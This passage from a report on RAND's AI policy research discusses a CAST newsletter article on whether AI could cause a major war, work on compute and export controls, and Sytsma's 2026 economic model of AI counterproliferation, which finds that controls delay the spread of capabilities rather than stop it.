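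It is harder to say whether the initiative ever belonged to CAST. The first CAST newsletter included an article by Jim Mitre, Karl Mueller, and two colleagues on whether AI might cause a major war. They examined six ways this could happen, from a shift in the balance of power to bad advice from AI systems, and thought none was likely to start a major war directly. Mitre and Mueller had both contributed to the 2025 collection, but the newsletter covered the old centers' output, so it does not show where the researchers worked after October 1.

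CAST still does some work on the subject. Its research on compute includes the use of computing power as a policy tool, which in practice is hard to separate from export controls on China. A RAND paper from August 2026 is about how much such controls can achieve, although it is again unconfirmed that CAST produced it. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models attempts to keep dangerous AI capabilities from people and organizations that cannot be trusted with them.

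In the model, each of these actors acquires a capability if its value to them exceeds its cost. After someone has demonstrated a capability, the cost falls as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. More actors then want it than the authorities are prepared to allow, and enforcing the same rules takes more work. Export controls and limits on cloud computing raise the cost again, but they only delay the spread. Sytsma recommends using the delay to control the other things an attacker would need to turn a capability into harm, since these may remain scarce after the AI models are widely available. The model is deliberately simplified, so it is better at explaining why controls weaken than at predicting how long they will last.
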